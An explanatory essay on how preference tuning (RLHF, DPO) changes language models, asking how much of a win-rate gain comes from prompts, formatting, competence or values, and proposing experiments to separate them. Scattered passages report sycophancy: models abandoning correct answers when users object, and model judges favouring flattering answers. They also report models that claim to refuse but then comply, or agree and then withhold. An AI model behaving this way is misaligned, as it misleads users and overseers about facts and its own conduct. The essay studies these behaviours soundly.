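# How much of preference tuning is adaptation to users' prompts and formats, and how much is a change in values

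## Preference tuning and what it can change

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which people, or another model standing in for them, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then adjust the model to make answers like the chosen ones more probable. They usually report the result as the share of comparisons the model wins against some other model. A higher share can have several causes. The model may have had practice on the kind of prompt used in the comparison. Its answers may be longer, better laid out or contain fewer mistakes. Or the model may now rank honesty, loyalty and caution differently when they conflict. The comparisons do not record which of these happened, and each gives different grounds for predicting what the model will do elsewhere.

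### From pretrained model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Most of what the model can later do comes from this stage, but the model is not yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, explains that a base model continues a user's text instead of answering it. It may well follow a question about misconduct at work with three more questions, as on a forum page.

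In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example answers to prompts and train the model to imitate them by raising the probability it assigns to each token in those answers. Each example shows one acceptable answer, but not which of its features matter or what a slightly worse answer would look like.

Comparisons supply some of that missing information. In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, typically ones that the SFT model wrote, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives any answer a score. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

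$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

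Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, PPO) makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Without a brake, the model would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model, which is normally the SFT model, and maximise the average over prompts and answers of

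$$r(x,y) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

In this expression, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model. The KL divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, while a smaller one leaves it more room to change in ways that increase reward.

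Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution: the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. For one pair of answers the loss is

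$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). The quantity $h(y)$ is positive when the model in training gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one. Training lowers the average of $L$ over all pairs. At the outset the model and its reference are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose that training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the largest updates.

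The exact solution multiplies probabilities that the reference model already assigns. An answer that the reference model would almost never give needs a very large reward to become common, so preference tuning works mostly by reordering answers already within reach. (The superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that abilities come from pretraining and later training mainly teaches style and format, goes a good deal further than this arithmetic.)

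Neither formula separates the reasons for a choice. If the chosen answer is tidier, more accurate and more cautious than the rejected one, the loss credits the whole text and combines the three differences into one score. Bradley-Terry also assumes a single scale of quality. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of the theory, lists two ways real choices break that assumption: people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and different annotators want different things. The second problem especially affects values. When annotators split evenly over which consideration should win, the best-fitting scores are equal and the data push in neither direction, whereas a preference for clear headings that nearly all annotators share adds up across thousands of pairs.

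Preference tuning is now one stage in a longer training sequence. According to Lambert, the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 began with SFT on about a million examples, followed by preference tuning on about a million pairs and a short round of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek R1's training focused mostly on checkable reasoning problems and added preference reward models near the end. By 2026, several developers were training separate specialists and merging them into one final model. Leading companies do not publish the full details of their pipelines, so much of the usable evidence comes from open families such as Tülu and OLMo, whose developers release the model after each stage.

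### How developers measure a gain

The standard measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, or to a fixed reference answer. The judge may be a person or, far more cheaply, another language model. The test prompts are held out of training, but they normally come from the same collection as the training prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) already used this approach, evaluating InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, mainly by human ratings on prompts "from the same source as our training distribution".

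Experiments by Rafailov and colleagues show how much a win rate depends on the texts and human summaries used in the test. They trained a model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, then had GPT-4 compare its summaries of unseen posts with summaries written by people. The model won about 61% of the time. On news articles, which its preference data had not covered, it won 36%. The human summaries were different too, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the drop came from weaker transfer and how much from the change in human summaries.

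Which method wins a comparison can also depend on the judge and its instructions. GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so Rafailov and colleagues wrote a second instruction that also asked which summary was more concise. When DPO summaries were compared directly with PPO summaries, DPO won 47% of the time under the plain instruction, 54% under the one that mentioned concision, and 58% with human judges. GPT-4 still agreed with individual people about as often as people agreed with each other (67% against 65%), but that reflects how much people's preferences vary as much as it reflects GPT-4's quality as a judge.

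### Four sources of a higher win rate

A user might tell an assistant that a colleague is claiming expenses for trips she never took and that their manager signs the claims, and ask what to do. The table gives a plain answer and three rewrites, each differing from it in one way.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Starting answer | Report it. Write down the dates and amounts, and take them to your manager. |
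| Different format | That sounds like a stressful position to be in. Here are your next steps: (1) Report it. (2) Write down the dates and amounts. (3) Take them to your manager. |
| Greater competence | Report it. Write down the dates and amounts, and take them to the audit team, since your manager approved the claims. |
| Different value | Talk to her first. Write down the dates and amounts, and take them to your manager only if she will not repay the money. |

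Format adaptation changes length, layout, tone or other aspects of presentation while the substance stays fixed. The numbered version gives the same advice as the starting answer, and many judges would prefer it. Lambert gives a real example in which the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model explains RLHF before and after DPO. The SFT model wrote four paragraphs of prose, while the DPO model wrote numbered points with bold labels, followed by a list of applications and a list of challenges. Lambert fairly describes the information as similar, although the longer answer also names techniques that the shorter one leaves out, as extra length often adds some content.

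A competence gain is an improvement in correctness or usefulness that nearly everyone would recognise once they had the facts. The third answer in the table is an example, because it uses the fact that the manager is part of the problem, which the starting answer missed. Preference tuning can produce such gains even though it mostly reorders existing answers. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, a newsletter post from 2024, quotes Meta's explanation that Llama 3 sometimes produced the right chain of reasoning on hard questions but did not reliably select it, and that training on preference rankings improved the selection.

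Value change is a change in which considerations or positions a model favours when they conflict. The last answer keeps the same plain style and the same flaw about the manager, but puts mercy towards the colleague ahead of the duty to report. This might simply be worse advice, because a warning gives her time to hide the evidence, in which case the difference is one of competence. Roughly, a difference is one of values when further facts would not settle it. Two people who agree on all the facts of the case can still disagree about whether she deserves a private word first.

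Prompt adaptation, improvement that comes from training on prompts like those in the evaluation, has no row in the table because a single answer cannot show it. It describes which prompts the model improves on, whereas the other three describe what improves. For example, the tuned model might now send users to the audit team whenever they describe a problem at work in a chat message, but still make the old mistake when a charity asks it to draft a procedure for reporting fraud. The model has become more competent, but only on some prompts. A change in layout or in an ethical priority can be limited in the same way.

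Researchers build answer pairs of this sort to find out what a judge responds to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. A second rewrite produced a new plain version, so that the model had rewritten both answers in the pair. Even so, isolating one feature is hard. In their sample pair on the benefits of exercise, the plain answer is one short sentence. The "longer" rewrite adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes of aerobic activity a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol, so the two answers differ in content as well as length.

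### Refusal, hedging, neutrality and flattery

Some behaviours involve both a manner of answering and a choice about what matters. Suppose the user asks for help reading the colleague's private messages to gather proof. A refusal puts her privacy ahead of the user's wish for evidence, but it also has a tone and may include an apology. Developers teach refusals directly through preference data. Interconnects describes how, for a request the model should decline, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected answer complies with the request.

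In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately code whether the model delivers what the user asked for, what reason it gives for declining, and how it phrases the refusal. They judge compliance by what the answer contains, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then supply the content, or agree to help and then withhold it. Across 16 models and 200 harmful prompts, the models complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%, and most of them justified their refusals on ethical grounds more than by citing company rules. A change in how often a model declines the same requests may reflect a change in values, while a change in its apologies is a change in format. A change in the stated reason is harder to classify, since "this would violate her privacy" can express a priority or be a stock phrase that annotators happened to like.

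Hedging can similarly reflect a change in wording or a change in priorities. "You may wish to consider raising this with someone" is softer than "report it" but recommends the same act. In an answer that lists considerations and recommends nothing, caution has taken priority over usefulness. A hedge can also be accurate because the law is unclear, in which case it shows competence. Hedging also differs from refusal in practice, as none of the 77 refusals that Li and colleagues coded by hand contained a hedge.

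A shift towards neutral answers is harder to classify as adaptation or a change in values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) treat values as hidden positions that researchers can only infer from stances, the explicit positions in a model's answers. They sort stances into support, neutral and oppose, so a model that moves from supporting immigration to neutrality has changed its expressed values by their measure. But they also find that training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, makes models more neutral on many topics, which they suggest is likely because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers in the style of a refusal. If so, their measure would count a habit of phrasing copied from GPT-3.5 as a change in values.

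There is also no agreement on what a neutral answer is. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that every answer on a political topic takes some position, and that neutrality can only be approximated. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead uses a standard that researchers can measure, equal approval from people on both sides of an issue. Across 20 issues, answers written to be balanced came close to this standard, with an average approval gap below 5%. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models in 16 languages to argue for a position, argue against it, and write neutrally, and then located the neutral text between the two argued ones. Its location varied with the language of the prompt, which accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. Since neutral text has a location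 that can shift, it makes sense to ask whether tuning has moved it.

Flattery divides most clearly into separate behaviours. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether a model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how warmly it evaluates the position or the person. There is evidence that models process the two separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) gave models simple problems with a user's claim attached (for instance that 18 − 12 is 5) and recorded the internal activity that went with false agreement, correct agreement and praise. Each behaviour had its own direction in that activity, and adding more of one direction increased that behaviour while leaving the others nearly unchanged.

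For the user with the dishonest colleague, "it's thoughtful of you to worry about this" is therefore a matter of tone. If the model drops its advice to report as soon as the user sounds reluctant, it has put pleasing the user ahead of its own assessment. Either change can raise a win rate when the judge is a model. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that model judges chose the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

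### A working test for value change

These cases suggest testing whether a change persists across different wordings, formats and tasks, as a change in values should. The test compares the tuned model with the model before tuning on requests where considerations conflict. One could ask about the expense claims in a worried message and in a formal email, request a one-word answer and then a full page, and ask for a company policy or a newspaper advice column on the same dilemma. If the tuned model favours the private word more than its predecessor did in all of these, the natural interpretation is that its values changed. If it does so only in chat-style advice, the change is narrower.

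Each part of the test addresses a known source of error. One source is the wording of the request. Amayuelas and colleagues found that 88% of all the variation in their neutral texts was between differently phrased requests on the same topic, in the same language, to the same model, so one answer is very poor evidence of a position. Another source is the format of the question. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated its measurements under five question templates. The shifts produced by training remained visible, but their size depended partly on the template.

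The task also affects which choices a model makes, and most earlier checks didn't vary it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same pairwise choices with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Rankings of countries differed significantly between contexts in 37% of 300 pairwise comparisons. In a second experiment, the ordering of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same across contexts, but the implied exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

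Models thus vary a good deal from task to task whatever their training, so a shift can pass the test without identical answers on every task. It passes if the difference that tuning made keeps the same direction across tasks. A shift that fails may still be real on some tasks, and it may be large enough to matter to people who use the model for them.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a user objected to a correct factual answer, OLMo 3 abandoned it 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. These figures average over eleven phrasings of the objection, so the increase does not depend on a single wording. Training on similar prompts is an unlikely explanation, because only 11 training examples, about 0.004% of the data, involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model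 abandoning a correct answer. However, every question was multiple-choice with a known answer, so it remains open whether the same deference extends to advice or moral disputes. Preference tuning also does not always have this effect, since the official Tülu 3 model abandoned correct answers slightly less often after DPO than before.

The distinction matters because developers and regulators want to know how a model will behave in situations that no one thought to include in training. Lambert notes that many models with large gains on automatic chat leaderboards did not perform as well in general use, and that some got worse at mathematics or coding. Conduct is harder to check than mathematics. For example, a model might find false expense claims while reconciling a company's accounts, with no user asking for advice and no judge comparing answers. If its win rate came from numbered steps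 and a sympathetic opening, that win rate is a reason to expect a readable report, but it is weak evidence about whether the report will mention the claims.

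## How a measured gain can be divided

Practice on users' prompts, changes in layout, and a change in values can all raise a win rate. Whether it is meaningful to assign a number of points to each cause depends on what we can learn from comparison data in principle, and on which models researchers have trained and compared.

### What the optimum implies about prompts

The exact solution behind DPO is a useful starting point. Written in full, the best model under a KL penalty is

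$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. If we divide this formula for one answer by the same formula for another, $Z(x)$ drops out. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

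Tuning therefore shifts the log-odds between two answers (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, their rewards differ by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5, then the answer with the higher reward becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other.

Suppose annotators enjoy cooking questions and would add five points to any answer to them. This bonus cancels in every comparison, like the prompt-only term in the derivation of DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the optimal model unchanged. So prompt adaptation can't consist of learning such a term. But a preference that depends on the prompt and the answer together can matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of conciseness, since the ideal summary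 is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing. A model has to learn this difference from comparisons on both kinds of task.

Training on the right mix of prompts can help only because data are limited or because many prompts share parameters. The training objective is an average over prompts, weighted by how often each occurs. If the model can set its answer to each prompt separately, it can maximise each prompt's term separately, and the weight on a term does not change which answer maximises it. So with unlimited data and capacity, the optimal answer to a prompt is the same whether the prompt is common or rare, as long as it occurs at all.

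Suppose judges prefer numbered steps by one point on user prompts and plain prose by one point on generic prompts, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference model uses steps half the time. A model that can treat the two kinds of prompt separately will use steps on 73% of user prompts and 27% of generic ones, whatever the mix of training prompts. If the model instead shares one setting for how often to use steps across both kinds, its best log-odds are the average reward difference across the training prompts. If 80% of those are user prompts, the average is 0.6 and the model uses steps 65% of the time on both kinds. With an even mix, it uses them half the time.

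The number of pairs also matters in DPO. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, of the reward functions the model can express, DPO finds the one closest to the true reward, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data. The weights matter only when the model can't express the true reward exactly. In the paper's example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has one parameter, which can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. When most of the pairs compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises the first and so lowers the second, which is the best answer. The average reward falls below that of the untuned model, even with unlimited comparisons generated from the true rewards.

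Limited data give the prompt mix another way to matter. Fitting a reward model and training with DPO are both forms of maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied this method in the case where training and test inputs differ but the right response to each input stays the same. If some setting of the parameters matches the truth exactly, the excess error on the test inputs is at most of the order of

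$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\, \mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and the matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measure how much information the training and test inputs provide about the parameters. A poorly matched training mix increases the numerator, but doubling the data still roughly halves the bound. If no parameter setting matches the truth, more data will not fix the mismatch. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that maximum likelihood then finds the best fit for the training inputs, which can be far from the best fit for the test inputs.

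Researchers disagree somewhat about which case describes large models. Ge and colleagues suggest that models with enormous numbers of parameters come close to matching the truth. Gopalan and colleagues point out that a language model still has far fewer parameters than there are possible combinations of prompt and answer, so an exact match is unlikely. An experiment could in principle help decide. If training on user prompts helps only because data are limited, its advantage over training on generic prompts should shrink towards zero as both datasets grow, but some of the advantage should remain if limited capacity is responsible.

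### When format and position vary together

Even with unlimited data, we may be unable to tell why annotators prefer an answer. Suppose there are four possible answers for the user whose colleague is making false expense claims. Each recommends either reporting her or talking to her privately first, and each is either plain or formatted with numbered steps. The reward is the sum of a bonus $f$ for formatting and a bonus $v$ for recommending a private talk. Every pair in the training data compares a plain "report her" with a formatted "talk to her first", and annotators choose the formatted answer 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that frequency means the two rewards differ by 2. We can therefore infer that $f + v = 2$, but not how much each bonus contributes.

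The table shows two reward functions that satisfy this equation, one that rewards only formatting ($f = 2$, $v = 0$) and one that rewards only the position ($f = 0$, $v = 2$). The last two columns give each answer's probability after tuning, assuming $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives all four answers equally often.

| Answer | Reward if only format counts | Reward if only position counts | After tuning, format reward | After tuning, position reward |
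|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, report her | 0 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Formatted, report her | 2 | 0 | 44% | 6% |
| Plain, talk first | 0 | 2 | 6% | 44% |
| Formatted, talk first | 2 | 2 | 44% | 44% |

Both reward functions fit the training pairs equally well, and no amount of further data of the same kind would separate them. They make opposite predictions about a pair that never occurred in training, the formatted "report her" against the plain "talk to her first". Annotators should choose the formatted answer 88% of the time if only format counts, and 12% of the time if only position counts. The same training data are therefore compatible with either no change in values or a large one. A model tuned on the format reward recommends a private talk half the time, as it did before tuning, while one tuned on the position reward does so 88% of the time.

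*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states that this kind of ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. The bonus for cooking questions is therefore harmless, since the optimal model is the same with or without it, but the ambiguity between format and position is not, because it changes the advice.

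Collecting the missing comparisons solves this. If the two bonuses add, one more type of pair is enough, such as a plain "report her" against a plain "talk to her first". If formatting helps one recommendation more than the other, the four answers have three independent differences in reward, which take at least three types of pair to determine.

Real traits are rarely perfectly correlated, but strong correlation causes a milder version of the same problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on answers from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset in which each answer has scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated the preference labels from a formula with known weights and varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data. When the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation barely changed,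 from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the scores moved in opposite directions, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. An ordinary held-out test would have missed most of this drop. The two scores have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset, so substantial correlation does occur in real data.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, a 2022 study of simulated robots, found that some learned rewards did well on held-out comparisons but led to poor behaviour when a policy was optimised against them.

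Data from real users add a further difficulty, because the people who write the prompts often also choose between the answers. Switching from generic prompts to user prompts can therefore change whose preferences the labels reflect, unless the same annotators judge both sets. Prompts and preferences were also linked in an experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, where annotators who judged helpfulness saw only ordinary requests and those who judged harmlessness saw only requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The reward models were given the goal that applied to each label, but their accuracy fell to just below 55%, not much better than guessing, when each goal was paired with the other goal's prompts.

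### A crossed experiment

To divide a gain between prompts and the training method, researchers need to vary both. The simplest design has four models, all starting from the same checkpoint. Two train on generic prompts and two on user prompts. In each pair, one model receives further SFT on the chosen answers, and the other receives preference tuning on the same answers plus the rejected ones. A single judge compares the other three models with the generic SFT model on new user prompts. The table gives invented results as log-odds, with win rates in brackets.

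| Training prompts | SFT | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0 (50.0%) | 0.30 (57.4%) |
| User | 0.40 (59.9%) | 0.90 (71.1%) |

Changing both ingredients gains 0.90. How much of that is due to the prompts? If we change the prompts first, they bring 0.40, and the change of method brings the other 0.50. If we change the method first, it brings 0.30 and the prompts bring 0.60. Neither order is wrong. They differ because the two changes together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects, and the excess is the interaction:

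$$0.90 - 0.40 - 0.30 + 0 = 0.20$$

If a gain is divided by adding one ingredient at a time, the ingredient added last is credited with the whole interaction between them. The same issue arises whenever analysts explain a difference by changing one input at a time. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on bank forecasts, shows that the contributions add up exactly to the whole difference in any order, but the order determines how interactions are assigned.

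Published comparisons often add the types of training data in only one order. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, tuned a model towards an Islamic ethical framework, first adding expert-written SFT examples and then preference pairs. When experts compared the SFT model with the baseline, they preferred the SFT model in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. When they compared the model trained on both kinds of data with the SFT model, they preferred the former in 28.0% and the latter in 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The SFT stage may already have taught much of what the pairs could teach, because the pairs set expert-curated answers against model answers that experts had marked as unacceptable. To measure how much the pairs add when they come first, the study would have needed a model trained on them without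 the new SFT data.

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) compares the methods more cleanly. It trained models to match the views of particular groups, giving SFT and DPO the same pairs and budget in each of 52 cases. DPO produced the larger gain in 83% of them. This covers only one row of the table above, and without a second row of models trained on different prompts, we don't know whether DPO's advantage depends on the prompts.

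The Shapley value, an idea from the theory of cooperative games, deals with the choice of order by averaging over all of them. For ingredient $i$ out of $k$ ingredients it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other ingredients, $|S|$ is the number of ingredients in $S$, and $v(S)$ is the gain from changing just those in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the ingredients in $S$ come before $i$. In the example, prompts receive the average of 0.40 and 0.60, which is 0.50, and the method receives the average of 0.30 and 0.50, which is 0.40. These add up to 0.90. With two ingredients, this amounts to splitting the interaction equally.

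An equal split is a convention, and it doesn't show that 0.20 of the gain appears only when both changes are present. For a developer who can make only one change, the relevant figures are the separate effects of 0.40 and 0.30, both of which the Shapley values would overstate.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, fully divided a gain in this way, though it came from reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers rather than from preference tuning. Their models answer questions with the help of a search engine. The researchers separated four roles (reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing the query and giving the final answer) and tested all 16 ways of assigning each role to either the trained or the untrained model. For one model with 7 billion parameters, training raised accuracy from 25.5% to 48.2%. They attributed 40% of the gain to reasoning, 38%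 to the final answer, 13% to queries and 9% to the decision to search.

These shares depended heavily on the scoring. The main measure required the final answer to match a reference exactly. Under more lenient scoring, the final answer's share fell from 38% to −5%, so most of its original share had come from putting answers in the required format. A share can be negative when a newly trained role makes the combination worse. Shares also become unstable when the total gain is small, and Chandradevan and colleagues report none for gains under four points. Swapping roles between finished models shows where in the process a gain appears, but it does not show which part of the training data or method produced it.

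Averaging over orders also leaves the choice of baseline open. In the example, the baseline was SFT on generic prompts, and a different baseline would give different shares. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found an extreme case in pretraining, where progress in algorithms could look unbounded measured against one reference algorithm and nonexistent against another. Shapley values do not make the underlying estimates precise either. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used them to divide recent improvements in language modelling, and attributed 60–95% to greater computing power and 5–40% to better algorithms.

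### Why percentages do not add

The example uses log-odds because win rates are bounded at 0 and 100%. In the table, user prompts alone add 9.9 percentage points and preference tuning alone adds 7.4. Together they add 21.1, so the interaction is 3.8 points. Suppose the opponent were stronger, and the baseline beat it only 10% of the time. If a single score for each model explains the judge's choices, as Bradley-Terry assumes, the log-odds gains would stay the same. The win rates would be 10.0% for the baseline, 14.2% with user prompts alone, 13.0% with preference tuning alone and 21.5% with both. The full gain would then be 11.5 points instead of 21.1 for the same models.

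The scale can also determine whether two changes seem to help or hinder each other. If the combined gain were 0.70 instead of 0.90, the separate gains of 0.40 and 0.30 would add exactly, with no interaction in log-odds. But adding the separate gains in win rate would overestimate the combined win rate against the equal opponent (66.8%) by about half a point and underestimate it against the stronger opponent (18.3%) by about one point.

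Medical researchers face this problem in factorial trials, which test two treatments in all four combinations. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines interaction separately for differences, ratios and odds ratios. *When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?* advises researchers to find a scale on which interaction is unlikely and use it for the analysis. Researchers can also report results on more than one scale. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) repeated its Shapley analysis in log-odds and found similar results, which gives some reassurance that the shares don't depend heavily on the scale. In the invented example, too, the share assigned to prompts stays between 55% and 56% on each of the scales used here.

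Interactions are also hard to measure. Suppose the judge compares each of the three new models with the baseline on 1,000 prompts. If we treat these comparisons as independent, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.11, and a 95% confidence interval around 0.20 runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.42. This interval includes zero, so we could not rule out that the effects of the two changes add. Using 4,000 prompts would narrow it to about 0.09 to 0.31. Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs with different random seeds, and we would have to repeat the training to measure it.

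### Adding a value gap to the labels

We can still learn little about values from the four models. Bhatia and colleagues found that chosen and rejected answers in standard preference datasets usually express nearly the same positions, and that tuning on them rarely changed the positions a model had acquired in SFT. When they tuned models on synthetic pairs whose answers took different positions, the models' values could change, though the results depended on the algorithm. Researchers who crossed prompts and methods using only standard datasets might therefore find no change in values and wrongly conclude that preference tuning can't cause one.

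So the experiment needs a third factor: whether the labels carry a value gap. In the expense case, the chosen answer could recommend a private talk in both versions of the data. The rejected answer would recommend reporting the colleague in the version with a gap, and a private talk in the version without one. It should be somewhat less complete than the chosen answer in both versions, so that the difference in quality stays the same. Formatting should be equally common among chosen and rejected answers, or format and position will be confounded again.

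Three factors with two settings each give eight combinations. Six training runs are enough, because SFT does not use rejected answers and removing the value gap leaves its training data unchanged. If the SFT models move towards recommending a private talk, they learned it by imitation. The effect of the value gap is the difference between the preference-tuned models trained with and without it. Researchers would need to measure the recommendations as well as the win rate, because a change in values might not affect the win rate if the judge rates both positions equally.

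### Adjustment and intervention

Training six models is expensive, so many evaluators instead take finished models and correct statistically for a trait such as length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses a regression to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This estimate is useful for understanding how the judge rates a set of answers, but it doesn't identify what caused the gain.

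Suppose a gain of 0.90 shrinks to 0.50 after an adjustment for length. The other 0.40 may include a gain in competence, because length is itself a result of training. If the answers became longer because the model learned to mention the audit team, which takes an extra sentence, the adjustment would remove part of that gain. Epidemiologists call this overadjustment, and *Not always towards the null* explains that adjusting for a step between cause and outcome biases the estimate of the cause's total effect. The adjustment also does not show whether the prompts or the comparisons made the answers longer.

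Adjustment can even create an apparent effect where there was none. Suppose half of a model's answers are thorough both before and after tuning, and the judge values only thoroughness. Before tuning, only the thorough answers are long, but afterwards every answer is. Tuning has not changed the quality of the answers, but all of the old model's long answers are thorough and only half of the new model's are, so a comparison at equal length makes tuning look harmful. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* warns that controlling for something measured after treatment can cause this kind of bias even in a randomised experiment.

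The tuned model in the example also never writes a short answer, so any estimate of how its short answers would fare is a guess based on the form of the regression. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not check for this problem, and suggests prompting models to write shorter or longer answers where the lengths do not overlap. Evaluators would then change the length and observe the result instead of relying on a statistical adjustment.

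Another intervention is to rewrite the answers. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tested this on film reviews, after adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. A simple comparison of average scores suggested that the reward model penalised opening vowels. Asking a language model to change only the opening did not solve the problem, because the language model also corrected the typos. The researchers therefore had each review rewritten again to restore the original kind of opening, and compared the two rewrites. Neither had the typos, and the estimated effect of an opening vowel was close to zero, as it should be. When they applied the method to leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than simple averages had suggested.

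This shows what a reward model responds to, but Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how this sensitivity carries over to a model tuned on that reward. To find out, researchers have to change the training. They could balance length between chosen and rejected answers, or reward each answer only relative to others of similar length, and then retrain. If the new model gained 0.80 where the original gained 0.90, the length signal accounted for 0.10 of the original gain, given the rest of the training setup. With different prompts or a different method, removing the same signal might reduce the gain by more or less.

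## Gains from training on the prompts users send

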